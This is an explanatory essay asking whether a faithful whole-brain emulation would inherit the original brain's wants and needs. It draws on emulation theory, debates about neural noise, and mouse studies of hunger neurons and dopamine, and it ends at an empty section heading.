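# Would a Whole-Brain Emulation Have Wants and Needs?

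## What a brain emulation is, and what wants and needs are

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain that reproduces its workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the basic procedure, informally called "uploading", as scanning a brain in fine detail, building software from the scan, and running the software on suitable hardware. Emulating a human brain remains a proposal, though researchers have built simpler models of small animals' brains.

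Whether a whole-brain emulation would keep the original brain's motives depends on how much of the brain it reproduces and on what it takes to want or need something. Many people assume it would keep them, since motives are part of what a brain does.

### The parts of a nervous system

A neuron is a cell that specialises in passing signals. It collects input from other cells through a tree of fine branches and usually sends its output down a single long fibre. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Schons, a physician who led a 2025 survey of the field, puts the number of neurons at about 86 billion in a human brain, 70 million in a mouse's and 140,000 in a fruit fly's. The millimetre-long worm *C. elegans* has about 300.

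In most animals, neurons signal mainly by spikes, which are electrical pulses lasting roughly a thousandth of a second. A neuron fires a spike when its combined input passes a threshold. Spikes from a given neuron look much alike, so the signal depends on when they come and how often.

A synapse is the junction where one neuron's signal reaches another. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron either more likely to fire (an excitatory synapse) or less likely (an inhibitory one). Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use. Neuroscientists call this change plasticity, and much of learning and memory depends on it.

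A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. To make one, researchers cut preserved brain tissue into very thin slices, photograph each slice under a microscope and trace the neurons from slice to slice. Because the tissue is dead, a connectome shows the brain's structure but not its activity, which has to be recorded separately in living animals.

Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine and neuropeptides (small proteins), that change how neurons and synapses respond, often over a wide area. They help set an animal's internal state, a lasting condition such as hunger, arousal or fatigue that changes how the animal responds to the same stimulus. For example, the smell of bread affects a person who skipped breakfast differently from one who has just eaten. Some internal states, called drives, push an animal to correct a bodily shortage or excess,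 as thirst pushes it to drink.

### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation, though everyday speech treats the words as near synonyms. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal chain of causes that produces them, at some suitable level of description. They took "emulation" from computer science, where one machine can run another machine's software by reproducing its low-level functions, as a laptop does when it plays games written for an old console.

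A footnote in their report makes this exact. Take a system whose condition at time *t* is *x(t)*. A rule *f* turns the present state and the input *I* into the next state, and a rule *g* reads the output *O* off the state:

*x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, *O(t) = g(x(t))*

A second system, with states *X* and rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition excludes a model that passes through different states and gives the correct outputs because *G* was chosen to produce them.

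Taken strictly, this standard is probably too demanding for any brain model to meet. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between two such systems can grow until they behave very differently. They therefore accept a looser standard, under which an emulation may depart from its original as long as it stays within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

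How much detail "some suitable level" requires is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll at the workshop that led to their report, participants favoured levels four to six. Level four is a network of spiking neurons, and by level six the model also includes ion channels, electrical currents and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells.

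*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 2008 distinction and illustrates it with a diary. Suppose a large language model, a program that learns from text how to produce more of it, has learned from one person's diary. It can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly on topics close to what the diary covers. If asked about a childhood memory the diarist never wrote down, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

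Not everyone uses the words this way. Schons himself calls language models successful "brain simulation models" in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, but in *Building Brains on a Computer* he denies that they are brain simulators. Brinz's *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* (2026) contrasts simulating a brain with duplicating it, and its "simulation" seems to include much of what Sandberg and Bostrom would call emulation.

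### The minimum, and what "faithful" adds

Zanichelli and colleagues also say what a model must have before it counts as an emulation of any quality. In the report's web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a "minimal brain emulation" has to meet five conditions:

- It covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- An accurate connectome, down to the level of synapses, constrains it.
- It models the diversity of cell types.
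- Its neurons are at least "point neurons", simple units without any shape that add up their input and fire at a threshold.
- It operates at the timescale of spikes.

The two editions define a "whole" brain slightly differently. The full report requires at least 90 per cent of the neurons, while the web edition requires 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume.

A model can meet the minimum and still be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues measure faithfulness separately, by how well the model's predictions match the living reference. The five conditions also leave out neuromodulators and plasticity, so a model could meet them without including any of the chemistry of hunger. In his *Guide*, Schons requires more of what he calls a biologically faithful emulation. He asks for interacting systems of neuromodulators, connections that grow and disappear, neurons with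 several internal compartments, some cells that are not neurons, and a virtual body for the brain to control.

Even that is a fixed list, and nobody knows yet whether it is the right one. A more open definition works better for the question of wants and needs. Here, a *faithful emulation* is a model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing the internal causes of that behaviour, at whatever level of detail this takes. If a hormone from the gut turns out to affect what the brain does, a faithful emulation includes that effect.

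A *wiring-only model* is much less ambitious. Its builders start from the connectome and, for lack of data, guess nearly everything else or give it one uniform value. As Schons explains, the equations for a digital neuron contain adjustable numbers, such as how quickly the cell recovers after firing and how strong each synapse is. Even one simple neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of these numbers, and a connectome supplies only some. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe the state of a brain's network in terms of ion concentrations, the density of receptors and the pattern of phosphate tags that cells attach to their proteins. Two models could have all the same connections and differ in all of these.

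Wiring-only models already exist, and a laptop can run one the size of an insect's brain. A fruit-fly model that a Berkeley group published in 2024 is close to wiring-only, since each digital neuron's activity depends on its inputs, the strength of its connections and whether those connections excite or inhibit. Faithful emulation remains an ideal, and an argument that holds for it may fail for the models people can build today, even though both are called brain emulations.

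Zanichelli and colleagues state in their preface that their report does not address consciousness or whether a person's personality would survive the copying. Sandberg and Bostrom also set consciousness aside. Their scale of success runs from a parts list, through an emulation with the full range of behaviour typical of a species, to one whose activity resembles a particular individual's more than anyone else's. Above these they place "mind emulation", which would have conscious experiences of the same kind as the original. They include it for its philosophical interest but decline to examine it.

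### Wants

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) introduces desire with the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup. If she cannot, she will feel an urge for one, find the thought of tea pleasant and her lack of it unpleasant, and keep thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes her state a desire and which merely tend to accompany it.

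The most widely held view is that wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. In this sense, Nora can want tea while she is stuck in a meeting and doing nothing to get it. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder instead ties wanting to the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine and adjusts later behaviour according to how things turned out. On his account, Nora wants tea if her brain uses the idea of tea to drive this kind of learning, which is unconscious. Other philosophers define wanting in terms of feeling. On their view, Nora wants tea if she is disposed to feel pleasure when she seems to have it and displeasure when she seems to lack it.

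In Nora all of this happens together, which is why one word is usually enough. In ordinary life the senses can also apply separately. A man who puts the bins out every Thursday is disposed to do it but may feel no pull towards it. Someone who reaches for her phone at every chime may be following a habit built by past rewards, with little pleasure in what she finds. A person on a diet can feel a strong pull towards a cake that he has no intention of eating.

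A *want*, in the broad sense used here, is a state that moves its owner to bring something about. This definition leaves open whether the owner must also feel the want, which is disputed.

### Needs

A being *needs* whatever it would be harmed by lacking, whether or not it wants it. People also use the word more loosely, for anything that some further purpose requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* calls these needs instrumental and the others categorical. An arsonist needs a match only because of what he is planning, but it would be odd to ask what a baby needs a clean nappy for. According to the philosopher David Wiggins, the categorical sense of "need" already includes the purpose, which is to avoid harm.

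A laptop needs charging if someone is going to use it, but few people would say that a flat battery harms the laptop. An emulation would need electricity in at least this instrumental sense. Whether it would also need things the way a baby does depends on whether going without them could be bad for the emulation itself.

Wants and needs often diverge. A child may want a third scoop of ice cream without needing it. Drives such as thirst normally keep the two roughly in line by making an animal want what its body lacks, but an elderly person can need water without feeling thirsty.

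### The argument in steps

*Experience* means phenomenal consciousness. A state is experienced if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with thirst. *Self-awareness* is a system's ability to represent itself and its own states and to use that representation, whether or not experience comes with it.

Writers often assume that an emulation would inherit its original's motives when they are arguing for some other conclusion. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, opposes work towards emulation but grants that an emulation would be, in a sense, "aligned or mostly-aligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with broad human-level abilities and goals that largely fit human ones. Schons initially hoped that transferring thought and behaviour from human brains would bring AI closer to human values, but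 writes that he is now less certain, given how fast AI is developing.

The forum essay defines an emulation by its behaviour alone, as a program that acts "truly as a human" even over long periods. A sufficiently good simulation would fit that definition, and the diary model too can write that it would love a cup of tea. The argument is therefore clearest when it starts from a faithful emulation, which shares the causes of the original's behaviour as well as the behaviour. It concerns wants only, since none of its steps mentions harm:

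1. A faithful emulation of a brain behaves as that brain would in the same circumstances, and does so through the same internal causes.
2. Motives produce behaviour of that kind. Hunger sends a person to the fridge, and affection makes her ring her sister.
3. So the faithful emulation has motives.
4. Whether it feels them is a further question. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects, tend to expect that it would; defenders of biological theories, who hold that experience depends on specific features of living nervous systems, do not think that the right organisation is enough.

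## Why a faithful copy should behave like the original

The first step of the argument is that a faithful emulation behaves as the original brain would in the same circumstances, through the same internal causes. The reasoning applies to any system that changes over time, including one as simple as a thermostat.

### State, inputs, parameters and a rule

What a system does next depends on its present state, its inputs, its parameters and the rule that links them. In a brain, the state includes the voltage across each neuron's membrane at this moment. The inputs include light, sound and the chemistry of the blood. The parameters are numbers that stay fixed over the period in question, such as how quickly charge leaks out of a cell. If *p* stands for the parameters, the formula that Sandberg and Bostrom use becomes:

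*x(t+1) = f(x(t), I(t), p)*

Suppose someone builds a copy with the same starting state, parameters and rule as the original, and feeds it the same inputs. After one tick, the copy and the original are in the same state. The next tick therefore starts from matching states, so it also ends in them, and the same is true of every later tick. Since the state determines the behaviour, the copy behaves as the original does.

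Whether something counts as state or parameter depends on the timescale. The strength of a synapse barely changes over a second, but learning changes it over days. An emulation meant to run for years has to treat synaptic strength as state and include the rule by which it changes. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the same reasoning to the growth of new neurons, which takes more than a week. They think an emulation that only had to work for a few days could probably leave it out.

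The builders of an emulation don't need to understand how the brain works as a whole. Sandberg and Bostrom say they need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules that update it from moment to moment. If the brain ties its perceptions together through synchronised rhythms, for example, a correct model of the neurons will produce those rhythms whether or not the builders know about them. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes this as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

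A copyist still needs to know which marks on the page are writing, and he may leave out the accents if he mistakes them for specks of dirt. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly accept that the builders of an emulation need enough theory to recognise which data are relevant, and some understanding of the brain's larger-scale behaviour to test the result.

The starting state is also hard to copy, since a scan of dead tissue misses any information the brain held only in its ongoing activity. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the emulation to have amnesia for the time just before the scan. They doubt it would lose much more, because people have recovered from comas and from near-drownings in cold water that temporarily stopped their brain activity. On that reasoning, an emulation might lose the intention to make a cup of tea but would keep a lifelong fondness for tea.

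### A neuron that responds to sugar

A hypothetical neuron that helps trigger feeding in an insect shows how this applies to motives. It is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, a point neuron that steadily loses some of its accumulated input.

Let *u* be the neuron's voltage above its resting level, in millivolts (mV). An input current *I* through a membrane of resistance *R* pushes *u* towards the value *RI*, at a pace set by a time constant *τ* of 20 milliseconds (ms):

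*τ du/dt = RI − u*, which from rest gives *u(t) = RI(1 − e^(−t/τ))*

When *u* reaches the threshold of 15 mV, the neuron fires, drops back to rest and starts again.

If the insect has just eaten, a drop of sugar produces an *RI* of 10 mV. The voltage climbs towards 10 mV and never reaches the 15 mV threshold, so the neuron does not fire. If the insect is starving, a neuromodulator doubles the cell's response to the same drop, and *RI* becomes 20 mV. The voltage reaches the threshold after 20 × ln(20/5) ms, or about 28 ms, and the neuron fires about 36 times a second while the sugar is there. An observer would say that the insect wants sugar when it is hungry and ignores it when it is full.

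The doubling is a *gain*, a number that multiplies the response. Here it is 1 in the fed insect and 2 in the starved one. A copy that includes the gain, along with whatever makes it change, reproduces the whole pattern, even if its builders have no idea that the cell has anything to do with food. Builders who do not know about the gain will in effect give it one fixed value:

| Model of the neuron | Sugar when fed | Sugar when starved |
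|---|---|---|
| Gain changes with hunger, as in the original | silent | 36 spikes a second |
| Gain fixed at 1 | silent | silent |
| Gain fixed at 1.5 | silent | silent |
| Gain fixed at 1.6 | 18 spikes a second | 18 spikes a second |
| Gain fixed at 2 | 36 spikes a second | 36 spikes a second |

All five models have the same wiring, but no fixed gain reproduces the insect's behaviour, including the average. At a gain of 1.5, the voltage rises towards the threshold but never reaches it, so the model insect would never respond to sugar and would starve. A gain of 2 might come from scanning a hungry insect and fixing the gain at the scanned value. That model would match a hungry insect in every test, but it would keep responding to sugar long after a real insect had stopped.

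### Levels of detail and levels of success

A quantity like the gain has to enter a model somewhere. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of detail, which they adapted from one that John Fiala introduced at their workshop, gives an idea of where:

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole brain areas as linked modules |
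| 3 | Analog network population model | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents, voltages and modulation states |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of transmitters and of the products of metabolism |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
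| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins join together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The gain is a modulation state, and modulation states first appear at level five. A model can also mix levels. The sugar neuron, for example, is a level-four cell with one quantity added from level five.

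The workshop participants who favoured levels four to six differed in their reasons. Fiala thought a model needed at least level four to capture what is specific to an individual's brain, and probably level six or beyond to capture everything that ion channels and chemical signals contribute to its computation. Others thought even individual traits required level five. Two participants suspected that early emulations would need elements from levels eight or nine.

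All of them assumed that an emulation can leave out detail below some scale. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption *scale separation*, meaning that large-scale behaviour does not depend on the particulars of what happens at much smaller scales. A laser has this property, so physicists can predict how its beam grows and fades without following each atom, but a turbulent fluid does not. It isn't obvious which the brain resembles. Stimulating a single neuron can affect an animal's decision about what it senses, so small causes sometimes have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if there were no usable level below which detail could be ignored.

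Their separate scale of success measures how much of the original's behaviour a model captures. The lowest levels are collections of data: a parts list (1a), a complete scan (1b) and a database that combines them (2). A "functional" emulation (3) produces basic activity of the right kind, such as deep sleep or wakefulness. A "species generic" emulation (4) has the species' behaviour and its full capacity for learning. An "individual" emulation (5) also keeps most of the original's memories and skills.

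Sandberg and Bostrom describe three higher criteria as poorly understood. A social role-fit emulation (6a) could take over a human job or, in the extreme case, fool the original's acquaintances. The second criterion is mind emulation (6b). A personal identity emulation (6c) would be a continuation of the original person.

Motives would appear gradually as emulations move up this scale. A generic human emulation at level four should behave as hungry people generally do, but reproducing one woman's fondness for salted liquorice would take level five. The first step of the argument requires level five, but no higher.

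### Noise and small differences

Real brains are noisy, and the tick-by-tick reasoning above assumed they are not. The noise has large effects even in a small piece of brain. In *Interplay of synaptic noise and chaos determines limits of cortical reliability*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2018) repeatedly simulated a small circuit of neocortex, the brain's outer layer, from identical starting conditions, switching off different sources of noise. Any remaining noise made the neurons' voltages diverge chaotically between runs, as did a nudge too weak to cause a spike. Randomness at the synapses most affected how fast the runs diverged.

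No copy will repeat its original's neural activity spike for spike, but the original wouldn't either if someone could return it to an earlier state and run it again.

In a noisy system, the present state, inputs and parameters determine how likely each possible next state is. A copy with the same rule and the same kind of noise has the same probabilities, though its exact behavior may differ. Similarly, two dice with the same uneven weighting give different sequences of throws but about the same share of sixes over many throws. Noise added to the sugar neuron would shift the timing of every spike and might occasionally make the neuron fire by accident when the insect was fed, but the neuron would still fire far more when the insect was starving.

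Some evidence suggests that cortical circuits stay dependable in this way. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) used a detailed model of rat neocortex and found that weak signals from the thalamus, which relays sensory input, briefly overcame the chaos and made neurons fire at reliable times. In recordings from living animals, single neurons fire very irregularly, yet the cortex responds quite consistently to a given stimulus. *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits* calls this the "variability paradox". These findings concern spikes in small circuits. They make it plausible that choices and preferences are also stable under noise, but they do not test whether this is true.

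Over a longer period, the tendencies of the emulation and the original can diverge, because brains learn. If only the emulation has a bad experience with an oyster, it may go off oysters while the original does not. This is compatible with the first step, which is about behavior in the same circumstances. The original would probably have gone off oysters too after the same experience.

### Shores's objection from noise

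The philosopher Corry Shores thinks noise is a more serious problem than this. He disputes an argument that Sandberg and Bostrom make about precision. Many quantities in the brain vary continuously, while a digital computer has to round them off. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that the brain's own noise already blurs these quantities, so a computer only has to keep its rounding errors smaller than the blur. For instance, electrical recordings from groups of neurons fluctuate by millivolts, against background noise of tens of microvolts. That ratio is at most about a hundred to one, and seven binary digits can distinguish 128 values.

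Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, answers this "argument from noise" with an "argument for noise". He cites experiments by A. F. Murray in which continuous noise helped an artificial neural network learn and coarse digital rounding hindered it. He also points to findings that the brain's irregularities follow a pattern called 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot classed such noise as "wild" randomness, in which extreme events are far more common than a bell curve predicts and the effects of one odd event can recur at unpredictable intervals. Shores doubts that a computer could easily reproduce this kind of noise.

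Even if it could, Shores sees a dilemma, which he illustrates with a slot machine. If a copy of the machine gives exactly the same results as the original, it can be used to predict the original, which was meant to be unpredictable. If the copy gives its own unpredictable results, it behaves like the same kind of machine but produces a different sequence of results. He suggests that a copied brain subject to wild noise could diverge so far from the original that the copy would be a different person.

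The writer Gwern replied in a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Misbehaving Machines*. He argues that computers can generate 1/f noise as well as any other kind, and can draw on physical sources of randomness if a formula isn't good enough. They can also use 64 binary digits where eight or sixteen are too coarse. He adds that divergence doesn't depend on noise. For example, a man might resolve, before his brain is scanned, to take up a religion if a certain remembered digit is 1 and to become an atheist if it is 0. One error in copying that digit would lead him and his emulation to opposite choices, even if their brains were otherwise free of noise.

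Gwern has the stronger technical argument. The term 1/f noise describes how fluctuations are divided between slow and fast ones, and such noise doesn't by itself make extreme fluctuations more common. A neuron's voltage also has physical limits, set by the concentrations of ions on either side of its membrane, so it can't jump without bound as a share price might. Shores's point about echoes is harder to dismiss. If the brain's noise is correlated over long periods, a copy that used an independent random number at every step would have the wrong kind of noise, and its moods might not last as long as the original's. The builders would then have to reproduce those correlations too.

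The slot machine example supports the first step if the question is about motives. A copy that pays out on different pulls but at the same rate has kept the original's tendency to pay out, and wants are tendencies. Identity is a separate question, because an emulation could have its original's wants without being the same person. Even on identity, a commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that noise alone would make an emulation no more different from its original than people are from their recent selves.

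### Unwelcome traits come too

If copying the causes of behaviour copies the behaviour, it does so whether or not anyone wants the result. Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, apply this to psychiatric illness. Their argument has three premises:

1. Everything the mind does is the work of the brain.
2. Human brains are prone to mental disorders.
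3. By definition, a whole-brain emulation reproduces everything that a human brain does.

Some researchers conclude that an emulation of a healthy brain would be just as prone to mental illness as the original. They specify a healthy brain since a copy of an ill one would obviously be ill. As evidence that people are prone to mental illness, the researchers cite surveys, including one in which 21 per cent of American adults experienced it in 2020. They say the argument is sound only if Sandberg and Bostrom's assumptions hold, and they accept that nobody may ever build such an emulation.

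The survey figures give the conclusion only limited support because they describe a population, and people differ in how vulnerable they are. An emulation would inherit the vulnerability of the particular brain it copies, which might be well above or below the average. Krzanowski and Krzanowski also define the emulation as having experiences like the original's, but the first step supports only the claim that it would be as liable as the original to behave in disordered ways, for instance by refusing to leave the house or checking the stove forty times.

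Linssen and Koene expect milder conditions to carry over too, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have trouble reading. They add that a crude emulation might develop disorders its original never had, including some "not found in nature". A trait inherited from the original could therefore look the same from outside as a copying fault. For example, an emulation might have no appetite because its original had none, or because the builders fixed the gain at 1.

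This reasoning would apply as much to a grudge, a fear of dogs or a habit of eating when bored as to illness. People who hope that emulations would inherit human kindness should also expect them to inherit less welcome traits.

### What "faithful" assumes

A critic could say that the first step is true almost by definition, because an emulation that reproduces every internal cause of a brain's behaviour would behave like the brain. The criticism is largely fair, and it explains why the step is hard to dispute. People can still dispute whether any model could reproduce all those causes.

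Sandberg and Bostrom list the assumptions behind making a faithful copy. A computer must be able to calculate the brain's activity, or whatever it cannot calculate must make no difference to behaviour. Scale separation must hold, meaning that a model at some level of detail can reproduce the brain's behaviour without including anything finer. Scientists must understand the components at that level well enough to model them. Emulating the brain and some parts of the body must be enough. If one of these assumptions is false, it remains true that a faithful copy would behave like the original, but it may be impossible to make one.

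A faithful emulation should be expected to behave like its original only in the same circumstances, and uploading changes those circumstances. Linssen and Koene think it reasonable to expect a person's needs, desires and goals to shift after uploading, because leaving a biological body is such a radical change. Even a perfectly faithful emulation could therefore come to want different things from its original, just as the original might after losing the use of her legs.

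According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it is "a strictly empirical question" which details a faithful emulation requires. Besides neurons and synapses, their candidates include hormones, neuropeptides, ion concentrations and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Anyone who applies the first step to an actual model has to show that the model isn't missing a detail like the sugar neuron's gain.

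## How hunger, thirst and reward make an animal want things

The sugar neuron is imaginary, but real animals have many quantities like its gain, and some of them determine what an animal wants. Hunger is the clearest case. Researchers can identify the cells that drive it in a mouse or a fly, record from them while the animal looks for food, and switch them on or off. Their results show what a faithful emulation of either animal would have to include.

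### From an empty stomach to the brain

When a mouse goes without food, its stomach releases more of the hormone ghrelin. Over a longer period, its fat cells release less leptin, a hormone that reduces appetite. Both hormones act on AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus. This region at the base of the brain helps regulate eating, drinking and body temperature. Ghrelin excites AgRP neurons and leptin inhibits them, so they become more active as the mouse runs short of energy.

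The cells are named after agouti-related protein (AgRP), one of two neuropeptides they release; the other is neuropeptide Y (NPY). They also release GABA, a common inhibitory transmitter.

In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) recorded from AgRP neurons in awake, freely moving mice. They gave the cells a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre. After an injection of ghrelin, the signal began to rise within about half a minute, and five minutes later it was 71 per cent above its earlier level. An injection of salt solution had no effect.

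Food shortage has a similar effect on individual cells. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015) watched individual AgRP neurons through a miniature microscope on each mouse's head. Of 61 neurons, 54 were more active when the mice were short of food than when they could eat freely.

### Switching hunger on and off

*AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson, 2011) tested whether this activity causes eating. The researchers used optogenetics, putting a light-sensitive channel into AgRP neurons so that light would make them fire. Activating only 800 of the cells made mice eat voraciously within minutes. The mice needed no training, and they ate rather than drank. They ate more when the light activated more cells, flashed faster or stayed on longer.

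The method also works on mice that have eaten their fill, so the light makes a mouse want food without increasing its need for it.

Silencing AgRP neurons makes hungry mice eat less, and destroying the neurons makes adult mice starve to death. But *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, a review, reports that destroying them in newborn mice barely affects eating. Mice bred without the AgRP and NPY peptides also eat more or less normally.

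Another review, *Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance*, reports that when researchers destroyed AgRP neurons in adult mice, replacing the lost GABA in one brainstem area was enough to prevent the loss of appetite. That area relays signals from the mouth and gut, and it becomes overactive without its usual inhibition. Adult mice without these neurons may therefore starve partly because this overactivity suppresses their appetite, and not only because they have lost an urge to eat.

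An ordinary mouse and a mouse that lost its AgRP neurons at birth both eat when they are hungry, but the internal causes must differ. A general account of how mice become hungry would therefore not be enough to emulate one particular mouse faithfully.

### What happens when food appears

One might expect AgRP activity to fall gradually during a meal, as nutrients reach the blood. Chen and colleagues found that most of the fall comes earlier. When they gave a food pellet to mice that had fasted overnight, about 96 per cent of the drop came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of similar size had almost no effect. The size of the drop depended on how hungry the mice were, what the food was and whether they could reach it:

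| What the mouse encountered | Mouse's state | Change in AgRP signal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary food pellet | fasted | down 37% after 5 minutes |
| Ordinary food pellet | fed | no clear change |
| Peanut butter | fasted | down 54% after 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter | fed | down 24% after 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter it could see and smell but not eat | fasted | down 39% after 2 minutes |
| Hidden peanut butter it could only smell | fasted | down 12% after 1 minute, back to normal by 8 minutes |

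When the researchers took the food away, the activity rose again, about ten times more slowly than it had fallen. Betley and colleagues saw the same fall in 106 of 110 individual cells when hungry mice ate. A block of wood also lowered the activity, but the activity recovered soon after the mouse touched the wood. Electrical recordings in *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* (2015) confirm that these cells respond to food and its cues within minutes or even seconds, so the rapid changes do not depend on the glowing protein.

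Chen and colleagues suggest that AgRP activity mainly drives the search for food, and that the rapid fall in activity ends the search once the mouse has found some. But if the cells are quiet during the meal, something else has to keep the mouse eating.

The same laboratory tested one possibility in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016). The researchers used light to activate AgRP neurons in fed mice for an hour with no food present, then turned off the light and offered food. The mice ate heavily. In *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (2019), the researchers varied the stimulation from five minutes to an hour, and longer stimulation led to more eating, even in mice that lacked GABA or the AgRP peptide. Mice that lacked NPY ate no more than usual, although the light activated their AgRP neurons.

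NPY therefore seems to prolong these neurons' effect after they stop firing. A model that included their every spike but left out NPY might lose its appetite when it saw food. Other mechanisms might still make it eat, since mice bred without NPY do not starve.

### What hunger and thirst teach

Hunger could make an animal eat by making food more attractive, by being unpleasant until the animal eats, or both. Betley and colleagues tested whether hunger is unpleasant by giving well-fed mice two flavours of calorie-free gel and activating the AgRP neurons while the mice ate only one of them. The mice later liked that flavour less. Hungry mice came to prefer a flavour they had eaten while the researchers silenced these cells. Mice also learned to avoid one side of a chamber when entering it activated the cells.

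In another experiment, hungry mice pressed a lever for food at a steady rate over fifteen sessions. When the researchers used light to activate the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice, those mice pressed about as much in the first session but less and less in later ones. The light kept the neurons active however much the mice ate, so food no longer brought relief. The signal seems fairly mild, since the researchers could not train mice to press a lever to switch it off.

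Thirst works in a similar way. The subfornical organ, a small structure in the forebrain, lacks the usual barrier between blood and brain, so its cells can sense the body's water balance directly. When Betley and colleagues activated some of these cells in mice, the animals began drinking after about four minutes but did not eat more. They too came to avoid the side of a chamber where light activated the cells.

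A drive can create a want that lasts after the drive has passed. In *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* (2023), researchers placed fed mice in a particular setting and used light to activate their AgRP neurons for 20 minutes of each half-hour session. The mice ate more during these sessions and later ate more in the same setting with the light off.

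### Dopamine, "wanting" and "liking"

Hunger also changes how the brain's reward system responds to food. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send fibres to the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain area that helps turn the prospect of a reward into action. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, measured dopamine there in mice while activating their AgRP neurons. Activation did not raise average dopamine levels when no food was present, but it made the mice release much more dopamine when food appeared. It also reduced their dopamine response to cocaine.

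AgRP activity therefore works like the gain in the sugar neuron. AgRP neurons affect the dopamine neurons without connecting to them directly. Bacharach and colleagues traced the effect to another part of the hypothalamus, where AgRP neurons release NPY and quiet a group of cells. They also found that activating AgRP neurons cut the rate of small inhibitory signals reaching the dopamine neurons by about 53 per cent, which probably makes the dopamine neurons easier to excite.

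In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced the pleasure of a reward. The psychologist Kent Berridge shared this view, as he recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), until experiments on how rats react to tastes in their mouths changed his mind. Rats lick their lips at sweetness and gape at bitterness, much as human babies do, so researchers can measure liking by these reactions, whether or not the animal seeks the food.

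Changing a rat's dopamine has little reliable effect on these reactions. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet rewards, eat more and work harder for food. Lowering or blocking dopamine has the opposite effect. Berridge concluded that dopamine mainly drives "wanting", the pull of a reward or of anything associated with it, while "liking", the pleasure of getting it, depends on other brain systems.

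*The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* (2023) explains that the quotation marks distinguish Berridge's "wanting" from wanting in the ordinary sense, which has a goal that the person could state. Berridge's "wanting" is closer to a craving, and cues can set it off. Nora wants tea in the ordinary sense if she plans to buy some on Saturday, but she "wants" it if she smells tea while passing a café and feels drawn inside.

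Addiction gives some reason to distinguish "wanting" from "liking". Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive. Berridge and Terry Robinson point out in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that if dopamine produced pleasure, addicts should then enjoy each dose more and might be able to take less, but this isn't what happens.

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls is less convinced by the separation. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he argues that an animal has to be motivated to seek whatever will reward it, so it would be efficient for the same genes to specify both the goal and the pleasure of reaching it. He treats dopamine-driven "wanting" as a learned tendency to approach rewards, which can influence deliberate action but is only part of motivation. His view is compatible with the rat experiments,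 since an experimenter can change one of two things with a common origin without changing the other. But it counts against treating dopamine as the only thing that gives an emulation its wants.

### Mice that starve beside their food

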